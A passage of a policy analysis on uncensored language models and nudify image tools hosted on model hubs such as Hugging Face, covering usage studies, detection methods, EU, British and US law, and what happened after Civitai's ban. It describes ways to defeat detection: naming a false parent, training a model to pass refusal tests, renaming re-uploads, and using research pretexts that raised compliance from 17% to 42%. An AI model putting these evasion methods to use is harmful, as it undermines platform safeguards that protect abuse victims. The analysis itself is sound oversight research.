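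*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, reports that the supply of uncensored models kept growing after thebloke, an account that had produced many popular compressed models, became less active. This is only a partial precedent for banning mradermacher, because thebloke was not banned and a ban might discourage successors. Newcomers would also need time to build up a following and a queue of requests like mradermacher's.

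Mradermacher had 21.5% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, the top five accounts had 61% and the top twenty had 86%. The same study attributes only 10% of downloads to quantized models, which is hard to reconcile with mradermacher's share. It identified quantized models by their tags, so it probably missed many.

Banning whole accounts would also remove harmless models. RichardErkhov has uploaded more than 26,000 models, and the 364 uncensored copies make up about 1.4% of them (10a Labs gives 6%, which does not match its own total). The three accounts are therefore a good place to start, but targeting them alone would be a weak way to limit the spread of uncensored models. A rule covering compressed copies from any account would have a more lasting effect, provided that Hugging Face could recognise them.

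### What the counts leave uncertain

The main weakness of the 10a Labs study is its unknown error rate. GPT-5 classified all 17,727 candidate repositories in a single pass, and nobody checked the results against human labels. If one in ten of the supposed copies were ordinary models, the total would be about 800 too high. The ranking of the largest accounts is more reliable, because even if a fifth of mradermacher's copies were misclassified, it would still have more than twice as many as Triangle104.

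The search could also miss uncensored models with bland names, because it relied heavily on keywords and known makers. It did not cover private files or other hubs such as ModelScope. It counted repositories, and two repositories may contain the same weights.

The figure for malicious applications is even less certain, because the classifier had to infer each one's purpose. It labelled 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that included hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

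Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure when two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand. The reviewers identified 229 projects that used uncensored models and classed 14 of them (6%) as malicious. They classed 11 of the 14 as "not safe for work" (NSFW) role-play, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and the other three as NSFW storytelling. At the same rate, about 100 of 10a Labs' applications would be malicious instead of 411. The two studies used different searches and definitions, so one figure can't be used to correct the other, but the gap shows how much the count depends on the definition of "malicious".

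Most of the applications also seem to have few users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of about seven each.

### Availability, compliance and harm

These counts show that uncensored models are widely available. The repositories Sokhansanj examined had 43 million recorded downloads in total by September 2025, only slightly more than one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users is unknown.

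Lin and colleagues count 11,598 uncensored models, but their total includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model that its developer released without training it to refuse harmful requests. The total is therefore not comparable with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals. Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of the models on five other hosting sites.

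Several groups have tested whether these models comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier version of the study.) Sokhansanj chose the 20 altered models to cover the main families and sizes, so they are not a random sample. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on political content, and answering those is not necessarily dangerous.

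Lin and colleagues found a similar gap, with 69% compliance for uncensored models and 23% for censored ones. Compression lowered compliance only slightly, from 72% in the original uncensored models to 68% in the compressed versions.

For terrorism, the best evidence is a 2026 benchmark described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The group tested 27 models with single questions without follow-up, and about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few to establish a general rate, but both results are consistent with the other studies.

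The benchmark also showed weak refusals in ordinary models. When the testers said a request was for research rather than for causing harm, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Someone willing to lie about their purpose can therefore get some of the same help without an uncensored model.

A model that complies with a request may still answer it badly. Removing refusals can also change a model in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared altered and original versions of two models on an economic task that involved nothing to refuse. The originals completed all 10,800 of their decisions, yet the altered versions decided differently. One altered model was less confident than its original, and the other was more confident.

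There is much less evidence of actual harm. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. The researchers also identified 52 web applications that ran on open uncensored models, including ten that offered help with hacking or malicious code.

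Of those applications, 37 offered NSFW role-play, with some overlap between the groups. The researchers count this as malicious, but sexual role-play with a fictional adult is lawful in many countries. Muah.AI, a paid service that ran on renamed Dolphin models, is a more serious case. Its users wrote role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service began to remove these prompts, and some users reworded theirs to avoid detection.

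NPR also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. It calls such evidence anecdotal and notes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of attacks. These cases show that some people use uncensored models for harmful purposes, but not how many do or how often the model made a difference.

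### How a hub could recognise an altered model

A hub can look at a model's description, its files, its weights or its behaviour. Each reveals something different:

| Method | What it catches | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and tags | Models that uploaders openly describe as uncensored | Renaming and an uninformative page |
| File hashes | Exact copies of known files, even under new names | Compression or any other change to the file |
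| Similarity of weights | Descendants of a known parent, usually including compressed ones | Deliberate disguise, or training a new model on the parent's answers |
| Refusal tests | Models that no longer refuse | A false parent, or training the model to pass |

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to find uncensored models. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it found 74% of the models labelled as uncensored. A second method, which also followed links between models, their stated parents and their training data, found 99%. This method can identify a model with an innocent name if its page lists a parent or dataset that the researchers already know to be uncensored. Both figures are probably too high, because the labels came from what uploaders had disclosed. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to earlier research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and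 Aamir, 2026).

Platforms can use file hashes to recognise a known file whatever its uploader calls it. But a newly compressed copy has a different hash, so someone has to find that copy before platforms can recognise it.

Software can trace a model's lineage by comparing its weights with those of possible parents. Bin Adil and Aamir sample weights from the same positions in both models and compare them with the same similarity measure used for faces, on which 1 is a perfect match. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 13 models, their full system picked the right parent every time and made no false matches among 107 difficult pairs.

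Other methods also work on compressed models. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), compressed descendants of small models scored 0.999 on a similar scale, while models trained independently or on another model's answers scored near zero. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses the harder question of which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third member of the family. With every model compressed to eight bits, its method identified the parent correctly in 423 of 436 trials.

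But knowing a model's parent does not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. For example, an uncensored version of Mistral and one fine-tuned for cooking recipes have the same parent. Compression makes them harder to tell apart, because at four bits or fewer, the rounding errors can be as large as the changes from light training. Similarly, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the general match with the parent survived compression to four bits, but a finer measure became much weaker.

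Merged models, which blend the weights of several parents, are another difficulty. Casper and colleagues listed them as an unsolved problem in March 2026. By July, Bin Adil and Aamir could estimate each parent's share of a merged model, in one case to within about one percentage point, but only if given a list of likely parents. Deliberately disguised models remain a problem for all these methods.

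The hub then needs a refusal test. It can ask the model harmful questions and count the refusals, or examine its internal activity. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures how differently a model reacts internally to harmful and harmless requests, and divides the result by the same measure for its parent:

ρ = gap in the candidate ÷ gap in the parent

The ratio is near 1 if the model still distinguishes the two kinds of request as its parent does, and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear. The test combines this ratio with a measure of how the weights have changed. It correctly identified 53 of 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 37 harmless ones.

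An uploader could defeat this test by naming an already uncensored model as the parent, because the two would then look alike. The hub can prevent this by tracing the parent itself and comparing the upload with the developer's original file. A more skilled uploader could train the model to pass the test. Hurtado did this with one small model, which still answered all 20 harmful prompts in the final check. The harmless models in the study included no quantized copies, so it is unclear how often the test would wrongly flag such copies.

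### What it would cost to check a whole hub

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Checking names and hashes on that scale needs little computing power. Checking every model against every other would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons, but the hub could instead check each one against the 37 known parents that Bin Adil and Aamir use, which would take about 107 million comparisons of small samples.

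Collecting the samples takes longer. Their tool needs about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, 2.9 million repositories would take about 97,000 hours, or 40 days on 100 computers. If each computer costs ten cents an hour, the total would be about $10,000. The estimate is rough because many repositories contain small models or no language model, while others contain much larger ones.

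Running every model is far more expensive. Lin and colleagues considered large-scale testing infeasible because installation alone took ten minutes or more per model. Installing 2.9 million models would take at least 483,000 hours and cost nearly $1 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, could afford that, though most research groups could not.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than the computing bill. When Hurtado applied the test to model families not used to set its threshold, it caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. If a hub had one million language models, 10,000 of them uncensored, a test with those rates would catch 9,000 uncensored models and wrongly flag about 109,000 harmless ones. At 15 minutes per flag, moderators would need more than 29,000 hours to review them all.

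The hub could reduce that work by testing only models whose names, stated parent models or user reports raised suspicion. If that gave a shortlist of 20,000 models, half of them uncensored, the test would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 1,100. But the shortlist would miss uncensored models whose uploaders presented them as ordinary fine-tunes, and more uploaders would probably do so once the hub began removing the models it found.

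## Laws aimed at AI tools and those who host them

Model hubs have mostly decided for themselves which models to remove. Older laws on intimate images punish the person who shares a picture, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act adds a duty for the network that carries it. Both apply only once the picture exists. The EU, Britain and some American states now also restrict the tools, which can stop such pictures from being made but can also hinder people who use them lawfully.

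These laws work best against a nudify app with an identifiable owner and an obvious purpose. They fit model hubs less well, because a file on a hub may be only part of a tool and its uploader may be anonymous.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce CSAM. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, about four months after the Grok controversy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the final vote as 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, though the vote was on a package that also postponed other parts of the Act.

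Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the operative text, which covers three situations:

- A provider supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A provider supplies a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making such material.

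The rule on safeguards matters most for general image tools. In the recitals, which explain the law's aims, the European Parliament and Council list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and checking outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. A provider must also correct observed or reported misuse. Tricking a well-protected model once would therefore not prove a breach, but it would be hard to defend an image editor that undresses people on a plain request, as most of the editors in Bouchaud and Semenzin's test did.

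The ban covers images of exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, but not partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. It would therefore exclude many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. It would also exclude cartoonish images, and edits to an existing nude that do not make it more explicit, such as a new background.

The rule on users also has a gap, because personal use does not make someone a deployer. A teenager at home who uses an AI tool to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore probably outside the ban, which leaves his case to criminal law. An EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create such fakes and then make them public, but someone who keeps a fake to himself could escape both the ban and the directive unless national law goes further.

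The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A nudify site with a turnover of €2 million a year would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. An order to withdraw the system could hurt the owner more, if the authorities can find them.

As with the labelling rules, the AI Office supervises systems such as Grok on X, and national authorities supervise most others. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

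### Does a hub place a system on the market?

The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day the ban took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, so a hub's legal position depends mainly on the definitions in the AI Act.

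Under those definitions, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. When someone uploads a model to Hugging Face, that describes the uploader much better than the hub. The Commission likewise said in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider.

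A hub might instead be a distributor, the Act's term for a later link in the supply chain. But the ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and does not mention later distribution.

The uploader may have a defence too. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act's recitals treat a model as a component that becomes a system only with additions such as a user interface, which a file of weights lacks. A hobbyist could also argue that sharing a LoRA for free is not a commercial activity.

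Regulators can reasonably reply that legislators evidently expected the ban to reach some open-source releases, since these appear in its recitals on what a provider must do about misuse. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems also does not apply to prohibited practices. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. This partly addresses the concern of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, but it also shifts liability to modifiers, who are often harder to find.

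A Space has an interface, so the argument about components does not help its owner. The owner is probably the provider, because they supply the Space under their own name. Hugging Face runs the program on its servers, gives it a public page and ranks it in search results. It could also stop the program at any time. A researcher from AI Forensics, quoted in the letter from the Joint Economic Committee, argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse the company from responsibility for predictable results.

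That argument is a strong case for what the law should be but a weaker reading of the AI Act, because running somebody else's program does not obviously make a company its provider. The recitals set higher expectations for providers that keep control through a platform or web interface, but a company must first qualify as a provider. Hugging Face is clearly the provider of any Spaces it builds itself.

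The ban is not limited to apps, and an unfiltered Hugging Face Space that undresses people fits its wording well. The difficulty is that the duty falls on thousands of individual owners rather than on the company whose servers they use. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, is therefore only half right to present the ban as likely to miss these tools because they do not need to be apps.

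### What the DSA adds

A hub that is not a provider under the AI Act still has duties as a host under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful because of a related activity, such as selling a product or providing a service. A Space that breaches the nudifier ban would probably count as illegal content, and the files it runs on might too.

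The hub must give people a way to report illegal content. Legally, a report makes the hub aware of the content if a diligent host could see that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The hub must then act promptly or risk losing its safe harbour. It must also tell uploaders why it removed their content, and larger hubs must handle appeals and suspend accounts that frequently post manifestly illegal content.

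How well this works depends on what is reported. If a woman shows that a Space turned a test photograph into a nude, a moderator can repeat the test in a minute. If she reports a file of model weights that somebody could build into a nudify app, the moderator has to decide whether the file counts as a system and whether its uploader acted commercially. That takes a detailed legal examination, so the hub could leave the file up and probably keep its safe harbour.

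The DSA also forbids authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads. Its systemic-risk duties apply only to the largest platforms, which usually excludes model hubs. In *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026), Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge consider these duties particularly well suited to gender-based abuse, but conclude that regulators have yet to realise this potential.

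The Commission said in July that it was examining the findings about Hugging Face and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). On 2 December it sent formal questions about nudify apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not to Hugging Face. The Commission has direct powers over all four services under the DSA, whereas smaller hosts are supervised mainly by national regulators.

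Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that this concentration on large platforms misses most of the harm, which they say occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

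Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also propose duties for hosts, app stores and payment companies, with liability for failing to prevent abuse. British bribery law already makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. A similar rule for model hubs would reward routine testing of popular Spaces. Under the DSA, a hub that never tests may know less about what it hosts and therefore have fewer obligations to act.

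### Britain's criminal offences

Britain has gone further by outlawing the tool itself. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes any program or electronic information made or adapted to create such images. It therefore covers a LoRA trained on abuse pictures, and prosecutors need not prove that the LoRA is a complete system or that anyone has generated a picture with it.

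The Act also makes it an offence to create or supply tools designed to produce fake intimate images. Both offences depend on the tool's purpose, so they do not cover a general image model that can produce abusive pictures but was not made or adapted to do so. This protects ordinary developers, but it also excludes many of the editors that abusers use.

Most cases against model hubs will probably depend on whether the hub knew what it was hosting. A company that unknowingly stores a disguised LoRA among millions of files is in a much better legal position than one that leaves it up after a warning. Britain has also allowed authorised organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM, because such testing could otherwise be a crime.

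### Minnesota and California

Minnesota's law, in force since 1 August 2026, restricts tools based on what they do. Whoever controls a website or program must not let people use it to "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The definition applies whether or not that person consented. Its list of intimate parts comes from the state's criminal code and includes the inner thigh, so the law can cover the bikini pictures that the EU ban leaves out.

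Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late July, shortly before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it applies regardless of consent, of what the provider knew or intended, and of whether anyone ever shares the picture. The law also doesn't protect providers that act against misuse, and it has no exemption for art, medicine or political parody. Techdirt, which is usually critical of Musk, agrees with much of this. It cites the legal expert Kathryn Tewson, who pointed out that Grok would break the law by putting her in a bikini at her own request.

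Minnesota's new law looks harder to defend than its earlier ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that ban in 2020 because it was narrow. It required intent as well as lack of consent, covered private matters and exempted protected speech such as journalism. The new law omits most of those limits.

The state can reply that a tool's operator rarely knows whether the person in a photograph has agreed, so a consent requirement would be easy to evade by ticking a box. It can also reply that being undressed by a machine is degrading even if nobody posts the result. These arguments justify covering pictures that are never shared better than they justify banning pictures made with consent. The EU requires systems made for intimate images to collect reliable proof of consent.

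Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it to challenge it. He has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt expects a higher court to strike it down and fears that people will then wrongly conclude that the courts approve of nudify apps.

California's Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, targets businesses that keep nudify services running. It covers services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. The law presumes that a supplier, such as a web host or payment processor, is liable if it fails to cut off a service within 30 days of receiving evidence of what the service does. Victims can claim up to $250,000 if a defendant acted with malice.

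This avoids having to find the operator of an offshore site, because its American suppliers are easier to identify and have more to lose. A hub could count as a supplier if it ran a Space dedicated to undressing people. It is less clear that a hub enables the "ongoing operation" of a site that downloaded a LoRA once and now runs it elsewhere, and removing the file from the hub after 30 days would not stop the site.

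### Section 230 and model files

Section 230 limits how far American states can hold a hub liable, because it bars treating a service as the publisher of its users' uploads and overrides conflicting state laws. It does not override federal criminal law, so a hub could not use it as a defence against a federal prosecution over CSAM.

For stored weights, the hub's case is strong. Someone else made the LoRA, described it and uploaded it, so a lawsuit over the hub's failure to remove the file closely resembles one over failure to remove a post. A plaintiff would answer that a model is a product, and that the claim is about supplying a dangerous tool rather than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed users' speed, because the claim concerned the company's own design. But a hub did not design the LoRA, so *Lemmon*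 helps the plaintiff only where the complaint is about something the hub built, such as its search tools or its hosting of Spaces.

A Space is less straightforward, because the hub's computers produce the harmful picture after the owner has uploaded the program. Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for developing the unlawful content, and courts usually ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. A hub can argue that it supplied only neutral computing power, while the owner chose the model and the user chose the victim, and a plaintiff can argue that the picture would not exist without the hub's hardware. The hub's argument is probably stronger if it had no reason to notice the Space, and weaker if it promoted the Space or kept it running after a complaint.

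xAI has much less protection for Grok, since it trained the model, runs it and produces the picture. The same is true of most nudify apps. A payment processor sued under California's law is in a different position again, because taking payments is not publishing.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment protects some computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government therefore had to show only that the order served a substantial interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

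Supporters of open models can argue that researchers study and discuss weights much as programmers study code, and that banning an image model also restricts the lawful pictures people make with it. Opponents can reply that nobody can read a message in billions of numbers, and that most people download weights to run them. *Corley* suggests that a court could accept both sides' points and still uphold the law.

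Nudification laws single out tools by the content of the pictures they make, so a court may apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on tools made to undress real people without consent has a fair chance of passing, but a ban on every model that can draw a nude would probably fail because it would cover a great deal of lawful art.

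In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, except where the material is obscene. The ruling offers little defence to someone who trains a LoRA on pictures of a known victim, because a real child is involved. It could offer more to someone charged over a model that generates CSAM depicting only invented children, which would be an offence in Britain.

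### Three files on a hub

Suppose a hub hosts a LoRA made to undress women, a general image editor without safety filters and an uncensored language model. The table leaves out the separate labelling duties.

| Law | Nudify LoRA | Unfiltered image editor | Uncensored language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudifier ban | Covers an app or Space built with it; uncertain for the file alone | Covers an app or Space that readily undresses people; uncertain for the weights alone | Does not apply to text |
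| DSA | Hub must act on a clear report if the file or Space is illegal | Same | Same, but only if another law makes the model illegal |
| British image-tool offences | Cover making and supplying it | Do not apply unless someone adapted it for abuse | Do not apply |
| Minnesota | Covers whoever runs the finished tool; uncertain for a hub that stores the file | Covers whoever runs it, even for consensual pictures | Does not apply |
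| California's supplier liability | Could apply if the hub runs a dedicated nudify Space and ignores evidence | Does not apply unless undressing is the service's primary purpose | Does not apply |

The LoRA is the easiest case morally, but only British law clearly covers the file itself. Elsewhere, its maker can point out that the LoRA does nothing without a base model. British law doesn't cover the image editor, because it wasn't made for abuse, but the EU's rule on safeguards applies as soon as someone offers it through a web page. The easiest way for that person to comply is to add a filter.

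The new laws on image tools do not cover language models that have been modified to remove their refusals. EU rules on general-purpose models apply mainly to the original developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does only this would generally not count as the provider.

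Older laws on hacking tools come closer to covering AI models. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data if the supplier intends it to be used for hacking or believes it is likely to be. If an uploader advertises that a model produces working ransomware, prosecutors can use the advertisement as evidence of that intent or belief. They would have very little evidence if the uploader described the same weights as a model "with fewer refusals", and a hub that received a complaint about that model would struggle to identify any law requiring its removal.

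## What happens after a removal

After a platform removes a harmful model or closes a harmful service, some users give up and others find the same thing elsewhere. The net reduction in harmful use depends on both groups:

net reduction = c × (1 − d)

A removal reduces harmful use by c × (1 − d), where c is the share of all harmful use that loses its source and d, the displacement, is the share of that lost use that reappears at another outlet. If a hub supplies 60% of the harmful use and a quarter of that moves elsewhere after a ban, the net reduction is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. If all of it moves, d is 1 and the ban achieves no reduction. Displacement can also exceed 1, which means harmful use increases, for example if news of the ban attracts people who had never heard of the service.

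The amount of use that a removal cuts off and the amount it displaces both change over time. Banning a downloadable model cuts off little use at first, because people keep the copies they have. Displacement can also take a while, since users have to learn where the files went. An early estimate of either amount could therefore be too high or too low.

### Files, downloads and use

Researchers can rarely observe what people do with a model on their own computers, so they count files or downloads instead. The two counts can lead to very different conclusions.

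In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models that imitate real people on Civitai and Hugging Face at the end of 2024. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 573,000 a month. In a narrower sample from Hugging Face they found only 197 such models, but with about 78,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had less than 1% as many files and about 14% as many monthly downloads. The comparison is rough, because the Hugging Face sample left out rarely downloaded models and Civitai's monthly figure is an average over two years of growth.

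A single file can also matter more than hundreds of others. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists Civitai's most popular add-ons as of January 2025. One, which advertises nudification in its name, had 363,060 downloads, about as many as 840 average celebrity models combined. It was not a model of any particular person, so a ban on real people's likenesses would not cover it.

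Downloads are a better guide than files, but, as with nudify apps, they do not show how much people use what they have downloaded.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Before May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual images of them on its own pages. Civitai could not control what people did with a model after downloading it. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 real-person models by hand across the two sites and found that 96% imitated women. Not all of the people imitated on Civitai were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

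Civitai users could also offer payment for new models through "bounties". Some bounties for a real person's likeness carried a notice that only "worksafe" images were allowed, but users requested explicit ones anyway, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

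Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media, which credits the figure to Wagner and Cetinic's research. That is many more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted, but plausible, because users were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

The site gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and other users copied the models in that time. Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to do this, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate archive site lets visitors look up a deleted model by its name, old address or file hash, and links to the copy. 404 Media used the archive to find more than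 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

### Working out the net reduction

The share of deleted models that reappear is not enough to tell how much a ban reduced use. If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and 5,000 reappeared, that would mean a 90% drop in use only if the re-uploaded models were of average popularity, everyone who wanted one of them found it, and nobody else found a substitute.

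The volunteers may well have copied the popular models first. The hundred most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai made up only 0.3% of the files but had 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6% of the total. This figure fits a simple curve in which the most popular fraction f of the models has a share f^0.4 of the downloads. On that curve, the top tenth has about 40% of the downloads, so the re-uploaded tenth could account for as much as 40% of the demand. This is a rough estimate because the curve is based on a single measured share.

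The ban also could not affect people who had already downloaded what they wanted. The table shows the net reduction in use of Civitai's real-person models if all use required a new download, and if only half did.

| Share of lost use that moved elsewhere | Net reduction if all use needed a new download | Net reduction if half of it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the re-uploads were of average popularity) | 90% | 45% |
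| 40% (the re-uploads were the most popular models) | 60% | 30% |
| 90% (most people found a copy or a substitute) | 10% | 5% |

The published figures are not enough to determine which row is right. The count of 5,000 covers only what one journalist found, so the true number of copies was probably higher. Nobody has published total downloads for the re-uploaded files or surveyed users to learn how many gave up.

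Some of the copies may predate the May ban rather than result from it. In July 2025, Transformer found a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress that had already been on Hugging Face for almost five months.

Hugging Face could help answer the question, because it records downloads. Outsiders can see monthly figures for each repository, but these figures are of limited use when one repository contains hundreds of models. The company's logs might show which files people downloaded.

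### What Hugging Face removed, and what stayed

Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer reported. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and one of their owners mentioned the archive project in a public profile. But the company had not banned the main uploaders by 24 July, when the article was updated. Kamachee and colleagues note that some models that broke the site's rules remained available after removals. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 5,000 were eventually removed.

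The re-uploads need not have been hard to find. The archive's hash search suggests that many were exact copies, which hash matching can identify even if they have been renamed. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the deleted models with their hashes. If Civitai had sent Hugging Face a list like this, Hugging Face could have checked uploads against it automatically, though it would still have had to decide whether its own rules prohibited the models.

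Models removed from one hub can remain available through an archive. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hubs whose uploaders advertised uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Of these, 8,318 were on an archive site that gathers models from other hubs. Civitai had removed 997 of the archived models, but people could still get them through the archive in May 2026. Many of the archive's download links led to Hugging Face, where the researchers found 3,820 files in 942 repositories. About 80% of those repositories had a missing or empty description, so moderators and users had little to indicate what the files were for.

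Most of the 23,947 models produced sexual images in general or copied protected characters, and only 935 (4%) imitated real people, so these figures are not a count of abusive deepfakes. They show that the archive can keep banned files available, but they don't measure how many people download them.

Wang and colleagues also describe a "mass migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules and about a month before the real-person ban. They suggest that the new policy influenced developers' choice of platform. A bulk copy by the archive or its volunteers seems more likely to me than thousands of separate decisions on one day.

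The number of such models created on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so developers seem to have stayed while other people copied their work.

Some people still find deleted models. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 41 days of posts on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people ask for fake nudes and others make them. They collected links to 1,451 openly sexual models. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once. This figure doesn't measure how many deleted models survive in general, since people link to an archive partly because the original is gone.

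### New models and single photographs

An archive can preserve old models, but it does not replace the site where people commissioned, promoted and found new ones. A LoRA works only with a compatible base model, so archived files become less useful as people move to newer image generators, and somebody has to train replacements. When the generator Flux came out in August 2024, Civitai users began making celebrity models for it, and by December these made up 44% of new Flux LoRAs on the site. The ban may therefore have reduced the supply of new models more than it reduced access to old ones, though nobody has measured this.

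Training a replacement model is quick and takes few pictures, though the instructions found by Hawkins and colleagues required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Many users no longer need a model of the person, because newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph.

That change matters most for people who are not famous. In Cui and colleagues' data, 56% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, although the classifier that sorted them was only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. Nearly all the sexual models of specific people that users shared on the board were of female celebrities. Even a perfectly enforced ban on models of real people would therefore protect celebrities more than it would protect, for example, a student whose classmate has one photograph of her.

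### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a service provider cut it off permanently. About a week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what happened next on 4chan and two other sites that they do not name.

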